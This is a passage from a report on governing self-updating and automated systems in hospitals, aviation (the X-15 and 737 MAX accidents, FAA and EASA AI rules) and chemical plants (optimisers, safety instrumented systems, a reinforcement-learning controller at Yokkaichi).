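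Hospitals can also wait to update a model until monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, one retraining and two recalibrations, each prompted by monitoring, gave better calibration than retraining every year. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues updated a model when incoming patient data began to differ from the training data, so they did not have to wait for patient outcomes. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than leaving the model locked.

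The evidence for fully continuous updating comes mainly from simulation. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulated a chemical reactor whose reaction rate drifted and a person with type 2 diabetes whose response to insulin drifted. Neural networks that adjusted their parameters as data arrived predicted both more accurately than retrained networks did. In a simulation, however, the correct answer is available immediately, whereas the clinics in Kopanitsa's study waited up to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

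Updating can also make a model worse. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting the score on 250 new cases lowered its AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving it alone, roughly as much as Kopanitsa's ward system lost through drift. The 250 cases typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, too few to learn from. In Toronto, longer training during updates made the model lose older patterns and fit the new data too closely.

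Sometimes a model needs no update even though its accuracy seems to have fallen, because successful treatment has made its correct warnings look like false alarms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can also appear accurate. If a model wrongly labels some patients as beyond help and doctors stop treating them, their deaths seem to confirm its predictions, and retraining on those records would reinforce the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* reports that evidence on how best to update such models is scarce.

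One safeguard is to test each new version before it replaces the old one. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a screening tool for resistant bacteria that its developers plan to retrain every six months and whenever performance falls below a preset level. They will use a new version only if it at least matches the old one on recent data. That rule can still let through false improvements, though Sunaryono found that at most 4% of the updates that gained more than 2 percentage points in validation failed to beat the old model.

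### Gains in drug factories

Evidence from manufacturing is thinner and comes mostly from the companies that built the models. At the EMA meeting, GSK reported that a model of its process for pressing dry powder into granules had cut the number of laboratory experiments needed to find good settings by more than 60%. The model is based on known physics and needs little updating. GSK also used a model to optimise the yield of a continuous process for making an active ingredient, but the meeting report gives no figure for the gain.

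RCPE measured less waste on its automatically controlled tablet line, but the report doesn't give the size of the reduction or any figures for faster batch release. Roche planned to install its inspection robot with a locked model, and said the robot detects defects better than conventional machines and rejects fewer good products. AstraZeneca also planned to fix its model for counting bacterial colonies after validating it. These companies expected to benefit from AI without letting it learn in use.

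### Which power do the gains come from?

| Gain | Acting without approval | Learning in use | Choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump: 2.6 more hours a day in the healthy range | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Tablet line: less waste | Yes | None reported | No |
| Granule process: over 60% fewer experiments | No | No | No |
| Children's hospital: error of 2.7 beds a day instead of 7.7 | No | Regular updates, which people could approve | No |
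| Simulated reactor and patient: more accurate predictions | No | Yes | No |

None of these studies let a system choose its own target, so they can't show whether doing so would help. Tan and colleagues' work on sepsis rewards came closer, but people wrote the scale that defined a good recovery.

There is still an argument for the third power, because targets can go out of date just as parameters can. A model that kept predicting sepsis by the old definition after 2016 would have had a target that doctors had abandoned, however often it retrained. But doctors changed the definition themselves, and they could give the new one to every model at once.

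An experiment on self-chosen targets could randomly assign people with diabetes to four versions of the same insulin pump, all with the same dose limits:

- a locked controller with a fixed target
- a controller that learns, with the same fixed target
- a controller that learns and chooses its own target
- a controller that learns, with a target that clinicians revise using the same data

Patients and clinicians would agree beforehand on an outcome score combining average glucose, dangerous lows and quality of life, and the pumps would not have access to it. Comparing the third group with the second would show whether changing the target helps. Comparing it with the fourth would show whether the system itself has to choose the target, since clinicians could copy a good target once the system had found it. If the score ran from 0 to 100 and typically varied by 15 points between people, each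 group would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

### Weighing slow updates against bad ones

None of the drift studies above counted deaths caused by an outdated model, but delaying an update could lead to deaths. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how a regulator could weigh that risk against the risk of a bad update.

Suppose hospitals use an alarm for a dangerous infection that affects 1,000 patients a month, and that early detection saves 5% of the patients who would otherwise be missed. A good update finds 4 percentage points more cases, so it detects 40 more patients and saves 2 more lives a month. A bad update misses 8 percentage points more, which leads to 4 more deaths a month. A full review takes six months and is always correct. A quick test takes one month and passes 90% of good updates and 10% of bad ones. In every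 case, the full review decides after six months whether hospitals use the update from then on.

| Policy | Lives saved if 20% of updates are bad | Lives saved if 40% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full review | 0 | 0 |
| Release at once | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| Release after the quick test | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The figures are averages per update over the six months, compared with waiting. For immediate release with 20% bad updates, the calculation is 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. Immediate release is better than waiting if fewer than a third of updates are bad, but the quick test does better in both cases. The 20% matches the share of false improvements that Sunaryono found on clinical tasks when every apparent gain was counted as an improvement, though most of those were probably less harmful than the bad update assumed here.

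A regulator might also give more weight to a death that an update causes than to one that it fails to prevent. If the regulator counted each death caused by an update three times, immediate release would score 9.6 − 14.4 = −4.8 in the first column, while the quick test would score 6.0, still better than waiting.

The calculation works only if the regulator has set a fixed criterion for a bad update. For this alarm, the criterion is missed infections, and the quick test would have to keep counting them even if the system changed its target to reducing false alarms.

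## How does aviation govern autopilots and software that learns?

Aircraft automation can act for hours without anyone approving its actions, but people set its targets, and its software stays the same until the manufacturer has checked a new version. Europe's aviation regulator doesn't allow certified systems to keep learning in flight, and its American counterpart treats such learning as a research topic. Past accidents show the dangers of both self-adjusting and fixed automation. In 1967 a rocket plane broke up while its self-adjusting controller was swinging the control surfaces back and forth. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing airliners crashed after conventional software acted on readings from one faulty sensor.

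### What an autopilot does

An airliner's crew dial a height, heading and speed into a panel, or let the flight management computer supply them from the flight plan. The autopilot and automatic throttle then hold these set points. To turn the aircraft, a simple autopilot might calculate

bank angle = gain × (selected heading − current heading)

The gain determines how strongly the controller responds to an error. With a gain of 1, an aircraft on a heading of 080° with 120° selected would bank by 40°. The autopilot would cap this at, say, 25°, and level the wings gradually as the aircraft approached 120°.

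The best gain depends on speed and height. In fast flight through dense air, a small movement of a control surface has a large effect, so a gain that suits thin air can make the aircraft overcorrect and swing from side to side. Engineers usually work out suitable gains in advance and store them in a table.

Many modern aircraft also have a protected envelope, a set of limits that the flight computers enforce even against the pilot. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the computers limit the bank angle to 67°, however far the pilot pushes the stick. If too many sensors or computers fail, some of these protections switch off and the pilot gets more direct control.

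The flight management computer can also choose a set point. The airline gives it a "cost index", which expresses the value of a minute in kilograms of fuel, and the computer finds the speed with the lowest combined cost of time and fuel. Suppose a slow flight takes 300 minutes and burns 15,000 kg, while a faster one takes 290 minutes and burns 15,200 kg. At an index of 30, the fast flight has the lower total (23,900 kg against 24,000 kg). At an index of 10, the slow one does (18,000 kg against 18,100 kg). The airline decides how much time is worth, whereas a self-directed computer would set its own index or minimise something else, such as turbulence.

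Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can take over a small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated, choose an airport and land there. Its designers fixed both this aim and the criteria for choosing an airport, such as weather, fuel and runway length.

### How much proof does a function need?

Aviation engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have. The grade sets a tolerable failure rate for the equipment and an assurance level for its software. The assurance level determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. The last column of the table gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

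| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
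| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures combined could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which meant each could occur at most once per billion hours.

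Nobody can test for a rate that low. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach that total. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Regulators also don't accept a design in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely.

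This arithmetic doesn't work for software because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so the manufacturer must show that it developed the program with enough care. At the higher levels, the manufacturer links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

The level also depends on who could get hurt. The FAA's roadmap for AI suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone's software even if a failure could cause loss of control. It recommends gaining experience with AI in such low-risk uses before moving to passenger aircraft.

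### The X-15, which adjusted its own gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1960s. It could climb from dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces barely worked, and return minutes later, so the right controller gains changed quickly during a flight. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controls, but the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

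This controller monitored the aircraft's motion for oscillations at the frequencies where instability was most likely. It raised the gains when it found none and lowered them when it found some, which kept the gains close to the highest stable value. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports tests of the controller at altitudes up to 354,200 feet (108 km) and speeds up to 6,209 km/h.

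On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 on its 65th flight when an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment affected the controls during the climb. The aircraft then drifted off its heading, probably because Adams misread a display. He may also have had vertigo. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

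At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin. Twenty-nine seconds later the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a steep dive, but high enough to recover. After another seven seconds, the controller entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself. The oscillation drove the control surfaces back and forth across their full range at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. The controller should have reduced the gain as the air grew denser, but the limit cycle prevented this. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

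The adaptive controller didn't start this chain of events, but it probably took away Adams's chance to recover. A NASA report quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that was stable under the conditions its designers had assumed but not under all the conditions it met. Limits on how fast the control surfaces could move had already caused trouble during development. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board's recommendations also included a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo.

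The MH-96's designers had chosen its target and its rule for changing the gains, but they had not shown that the rule would work after a spin at five times the speed of sound. The 64 earlier flights were weak evidence, since that many flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below about 5% per flight. Once the oscillation began, 17 seconds was far too short for anyone to review the gains.

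NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The US Air Force Test Pilot School later validated a much more robust adaptive controller, according to the Edwards page. The University of Illinois built it to adapt to any aircraft with electronic flight controls.

### The 737 MAX, which learned nothing

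Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise more easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

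Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the g-force was also high. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots corrected it, and two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser by about 5 degrees, close to the end of its travel.

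Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were even less likely to recognise the problem, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

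On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

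On 10 March 2019, one sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the other read about 15. This crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. When the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

MCAS was a small program with fixed rules, and it worked as programmed. A person could have read every line of it. People made the unassessed change when they gave the software four times as much authority over the stabiliser. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. If Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as catastrophic, the rule against single points of failure would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

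The corrected software, which did not need to be more sophisticated than the original, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is a locked model, from "learning" AI, which is adaptive. The X-15's controller would count as learning AI only in a narrow sense, since it changed a few gains but learned no new behaviour.

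A manufacturer may collect data from flights and use them to retrain learned AI, but it must put each new version through safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often it can update the AI. The roadmap therefore calls for ways to check each revision in proportion to its risk. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they already require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable.

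The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the safety case must cover the learning itself. Its roadmap doesn't explain how to do this, but mentions monitoring in service or repeated certification as possibilities. The FAA says new regulations may be necessary and warns that a system could learn something wrong and become less safe than the approved version.

Part of the usual proof doesn't work for a learned model. The manufacturer would normally link each line of code to a requirement, but it can't do this with a neural network's thousands of weights. A standard check that tests have exercised all the code also loses its value, because a single test can activate every neuron. Some networks also violate the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this claim about trained networks,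 but a frozen one can be perfectly repeatable. The harder problem is predicting what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tested.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of possible replacements, which found that no single method is enough at every assurance level. The methods included mathematical proof, monitoring during flight and limits built into the design. Some companies are avoiding the problem. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that some applicants are moving back towards AI based on explicit knowledge and logic because of aviation's strict standards.

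Under the FAA's principle that the designer is accountable, not the AI, responsibility for a task moves from the pilot to the system's designer when automation takes it over. The designer must also specify what remains the pilot's job. This can go wrong, as it did with MCAS. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to quickly correct a system it hadn't told them about. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

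### ACAS X optimises before take-off

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. The older version, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote for particular kinds of encounter. The FAA says the newer version, ACAS X, replaces those rules with weighted risk models developed through machine learning.

The designers give each outcome a penalty, very large for a near-collision and much smaller for an unnecessary alert. A computer on the ground then works backwards from the moment when two aircraft would be closest. For each combination of positions and speeds, it calculates

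cost of an advisory = its own penalty + average cost of the situations it could lead to

and does the same for staying silent. The results go into a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and picks the option with the lowest cost.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near-collision is 1 in 500 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with advice to climb, the expected penalty is 20 without the alert and 6 with it, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert is 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty of staying silent is only 2, so the system gives no alert. Raising the alert penalty to 25 would keep the system silent in the first case too, because the expected penalty with the alert would then be 26.

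The penalties define what the system optimises for, and setting them requires a value judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one near-collision. People make that judgement before deployment, test the resulting table in simulated encounters, and can revise the penalties if they don't like the advice. The system still benefits from optimisation, but the penalties and the table don't change in flight. Keeping them fixed also helps two aircraft on a collision course coordinate their advice so that they don't both climb. If one aircraft had rewritten its own penalties, it could behave in ways the other's designers had never tested.

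### Europe's limits on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more detailed guidance than the FAA. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts AI systems by their level of authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
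| 1B | Helps a person to choose | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person who can step in | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

These levels grade only the power to act. The paper covers only models that are "frozen" when the authority approves them, so it excludes systems that keep learning afterwards. It has no scale for who chooses the target, and the definition of AI it used at the time referred to "human-defined objectives". Applicants must also list the goals and tasks of the system's intended users, so a system that adopted a new goal in service would no longer match the applicant's description.

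The 2024 paper initially kept machine learning out of the most critical functions. EASA would accept models trained on labelled examples only below assurance levels A and B, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. It set these limits because there were no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives, and it intended to review the limits as experience grew.

The applicant makes up for the missing link between requirements and weights by defining the conditions in which the model should work and showing that the training and test data cover them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) works through this for a collision-avoidance system, starting from how people will use it. The description of those conditions can still be incomplete. Suppose a company approves a camera-based landing aid for certain distances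 and levels of daylight but doesn't mention snow. A snow-covered runway at noon would fall within the stated limits even if the training data included none. EASA calls such a case a "novelty" and deals with it by adding the missing condition to the description. A drug company would face the same problem with a tool trained at one site and used at another.

In November 2025 EASA turned part of this guidance into its first formal proposal on AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as preparation for rules on AI assistance and on teams of people and AI. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should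 maintain the current level of safety.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. They must also monitor the model in service for any drop in performance. This is close to what the draft Annex 22 would require of critical models in drug factories.

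The proposal isn't yet law. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency hadn't published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. An industry standard on AI, ED-324, was due in December 2026.

The first certified uses of AI will probably be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names software that warns of a runway overrun as the likely first, followed by software that detects other aircraft. Both can inform pilots without taking control.

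### Automation with nobody on board

On 3 June 2026 the agency published a draft of its next concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or not involved at all, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. The announcement doesn't list learning in operation among the additions. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't imply that learning in operation is allowed, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

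The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the draft's two forms of oversight for level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. The agency intends both to satisfy the AI Act's article on human oversight. That seems plausible for remote oversight if the alert comes early enough. The X-15 oscillated for 17 seconds, which would have been too short for someone at a distant desk even to understand the problem. Delegated oversight could react faster, but it is hard to call it human oversight unless people have at least decided what the system checks and when it must intervene.

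The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. If a landing aid would prevent ten accidents over a given number of flights and cause one, they would count only the one it causes. Under the proposal, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The level could not be reduced where a failure could be catastrophic, or fall below a set floor, and a board at the agency would judge each case. In 2024 the agency had allowed no reduction for machine learning components.

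This is a sensible idea if the estimate of benefit is reliable, and it answers the complaint that slow approval can lead to deaths. But the benefit is much harder to establish than the harm from a known failure. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle acceptably, so its designers might have argued for credit too. The draft also lets companies gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without controlling anything. This can show what the system would have advised, but not how pilots would have reacted. Any credit would lapse if the landing aid's target changed from preventing overruns to saving fuel.

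According to the blog post, the draft borrows the AI Act's definition of AI. Like the definition in the draft Annex 22, it doesn't require people to have defined the system's objectives. Responsibility is unsettled at level 3. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The FAA would look first to the designer.

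### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The association accepts AI that supports analysis but considers "black box" systems unsuitable. It points out that an AI system operating outside the conditions it was built for may stop responding or produce a made-up answer without alerting the pilot.

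The Lion Air crash supports part of pilots' case for keeping pilots in charge, though they have an obvious interest in making it. The captain kept the aircraft flying for as long as he countered MCAS, and the crew of the previous flight saved everyone on board by switching off the motor. Without such a crew, the system would have needed another way to detect that its sensor was wrong. Skills also fade without practice, which is why EASA, in its 2024 paper, asks applicants to assess whether their system will leave users less able to do the job themselves.

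The objection is less convincing as a rule for all automation. An A320 already blocks some of its pilot's commands, and MCAS had dangerous authority without containing any AI. MCAS relied on a single sensor, had too much power over the stabiliser, and operated without the crew knowing it was there. A ban on giving AI authority would not have fixed any of these problems. If applied strictly to all automation, the pilots' principle would also rule out Autoland, which takes over when the only person able to fly the aircraft has collapsed.

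The association bases its warning on the "current level of technological maturity", so its view could change. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050. Forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain given how fast AI is improving, and they cover only how much a system may do by itself, not aircraft that could decide the purpose of a flight.

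## How do chemical plants govern controllers that optimise themselves?

Some chemical plants let software recalculate their set points every few hours to maximise profit. This software is closer to a self-directed system than an autopilot is, but the company still sets that goal and the limits within which the software must operate. A separate safety system can also shut the plant down regardless of the optimiser's instructions. The same division of control applied in 2022, when a controller that had learned by trial and error in a simulator ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

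### From valves to profit

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the mixture at the bottom, and the liquid with the lower boiling point rises as vapour and collects at the top. More steam usually gives a cleaner separation but costs more.

Plants control such a column in layers, and each layer sets the targets for the one below. The table gives typical intervals.

| Layer | Acts every | What it adjusts | Where its aim comes from |
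|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | Second or less | One valve or heater | A set point from an operator or the next layer |
| Model predictive control | Minute or so | Set points of several loops | Engineers' weights and limits, and targets from the next layer |
| Real-time optimisation | Few hours | Targets for predictive control | An economic target chosen by the company |
| Planning | Days or weeks | Raw materials and production volumes | Managers, with help from software |

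A basic control loop holds one quantity, such as the liquid level, at its set point. Most use PID control, which responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A PID loop doesn't take other loops into account, so the temperature loop can disturb the level loop.

Model predictive control, the usual form of advanced process control, coordinates them. It predicts the effect of many possible sequences of moves over the next hour or so, and picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty for missed targets and abrupt changes. It makes only the first move, then takes new measurements and starts again. Engineers choose how heavily to penalise an error in purity compared with an error in liquid level.

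Real-time optimisation calculates the targets. The software waits until the plant is steady, corrects measurements that don't add up (such as more liquid leaving than entering), and updates its model to match the plant's current condition. It then searches for the most profitable operating point and sends the resulting targets to the controllers below.

Suppose a column loses 4/s tonnes of product an hour when it uses s tonnes of steam an hour. The product is worth $1,000 a tonne and steam costs $40 a tonne, so the hourly cost is

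1,000 × 4/s + 40 × s.

The combined cost of lost product and steam is lowest at 10 tonnes of steam, where each costs $400. If the price of steam rises from $40 to $62.50 a tonne, the lowest-cost amount falls to 8 tonnes, and the optimiser can turn the steam down without anyone approving the new set point.

The optimiser chooses the set point. It also learns in a narrow sense, because it re-estimates quantities such as the dirt on a heat exchanger before each calculation. People still choose the economic target, the form of the model, the product specification, the settings the software may change and the range for each, and they decide when to switch it off. If the allowed range were 6 to 12 tonnes of steam, an optimiser that minimised lost product instead of maximising profit would use 12, and one that minimised emissions would use 6. Both values are within the limits, but the company asked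 for maximum profit.

### The system that can stop the plant

The optimiser and the loops below it belong to the plant's ordinary control system. A safety instrumented system is separate and usually much simpler, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. If the pressure in the column passes a fixed limit, for example, the safety system cuts off the steam. The optimiser can't cancel that action or move the limit.

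Two international standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. Both grade each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL), which plays much the same role as an assurance level in aviation. The level depends on the chance that the function fails when needed, if the plant needs it no more than once a year, or on the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is in frequent or continuous use.

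| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A plant that seems to need SIL 4 should normally change its process instead, because a single function that reliable is very hard to build and maintain. SIL figures cover only random breakdowns, so guarding against mistakes in design and software requires the same kind of evidence of careful development as in aircraft.

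A shutdown valve may sit still for years, so nobody knows whether it would close. Staff therefore carry out proof tests at fixed intervals. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and the interval between tests is T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, and

average chance of failing when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2.

If safety equipment develops one hidden fault per 100 years and is tested every year, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. If it is tested every four years, the chance rises to 0.02, and the same equipment reaches only SIL 1.

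The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had an independent safety switch that didn't work. On 11 December 2005, a gauge that had already stuck 14 times in just over three months stuck again while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the operators' screens showed a steady level. The switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

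### One hazard, four layers

Engineers decide how reliable a shutdown system must be by looking at everything else that protects against the same accident. Part 5 of the revised IEC 61508 (IEC, 2026) describes several methods, and the choice depends on the industry. One common method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the chances that successive layers fail.

Suppose the column could burst if its pressure control failed, and the company will tolerate that at most once in a million years.

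| Event | Chance | How often things get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | | Once in 10 years |
| Operator misses the alarm or responds too late | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Shutdown system fails | 1 in 200 | Once in 20,000 years |
| Relief valve fails and the column bursts | 1 in 100 | Once in 2 million years |

Without the shutdown system, the column would burst once in 10,000 years. The company allows one burst in a million years, so the system must reduce the risk at least a hundredfold, which requires SIL 2. The yearly test in the earlier example achieves this, but with a test every four years the column would burst once in 500,000 years, twice the allowed rate.

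Multiplying the chances is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm runs on the same controller as the pressure loop, one fault can disable both, and the figure drops to once in 200,000 years. IEC 61511 therefore calls for a safety system separate from the ordinary controls, and it lets a company credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

An optimiser can make the risk calculation wrong without changing the safety system. The most profitable operating point is often close to a limit. Suppose a new target makes the column run at higher pressure, so that it goes out of control once a year instead of once every ten years. The alarm, the shutdown system and the relief valve work as well as before, but the column now bursts once in 200,000 years instead of once in 2 million.

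Chemical companies have a procedure called management of change that should prevent this. Before anyone alters equipment, chemicals, technology or operating procedures, the company assesses the effect on safety and an authorised person approves the change. Altering the safety system needs its own assessment under IEC 61511. Moving a set point within approved limits normally counts as ordinary operation, much as moving within the design space does in a drug factory. A change of target could therefore escape review if each new set point stayed within those limits.

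IEC 61511 partly addresses this by requiring companies to compare how often the safety system has to act with how often they assumed it would. But in this example, operators would still catch most of the yearly pressure problems, so the safety system would have to act about once every ten years. The company might therefore wait a decade for the first sign that its assumption was wrong, even though it had assumed once every 100 years. A cautious company would require approval to change the optimiser's target.

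### Thirty-five days in Yokkaichi

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician, could replace some of the predictive models in these layers. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives the main reasons plants have been slow to adopt it: they must strictly meet many safety and quality limits, and they can seldom run enough experiments to train a program. Detailed simulations can stand in for the plant but are often too slow to generate the training data, and predictive control is better established.

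The control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used a reinforcement learning controller to run a working distillation column from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), it controlled two valves on a column for butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at JSR's Yokkaichi plant. Yokogawa (2022) explains that the column separated two substances with similar boiling points, and that rain or snow could disrupt it by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID and advanced process control had not been able to handle these conditions, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

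People set the controller's aims, which were to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the products within specification while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. JSR chose the problem, and the developers expressed the aims as a reward. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of that reward the key to the method.

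The developers built a simulator from the plant's design documents and trained the controller there. They then compared its behaviour, including its response to problems, with past operating records. Next they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The controller moved the valves only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions, stayed in place, and the team had a plan for AI malfunctions. The project took 18 months, and the controller operated for 35 days.

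During those 840 hours the operators had to do little more than watch, and JSR sold the products. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in all. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller had used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level and had stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same control model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown.

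These results come from the companies that built and used the controller. Trade reports such as JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* and Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* repeat their account. The 40% saving is relative to people working valves by hand, so it doesn't show how much a well-designed predictive controller would have saved, if one could have handled the column at all.

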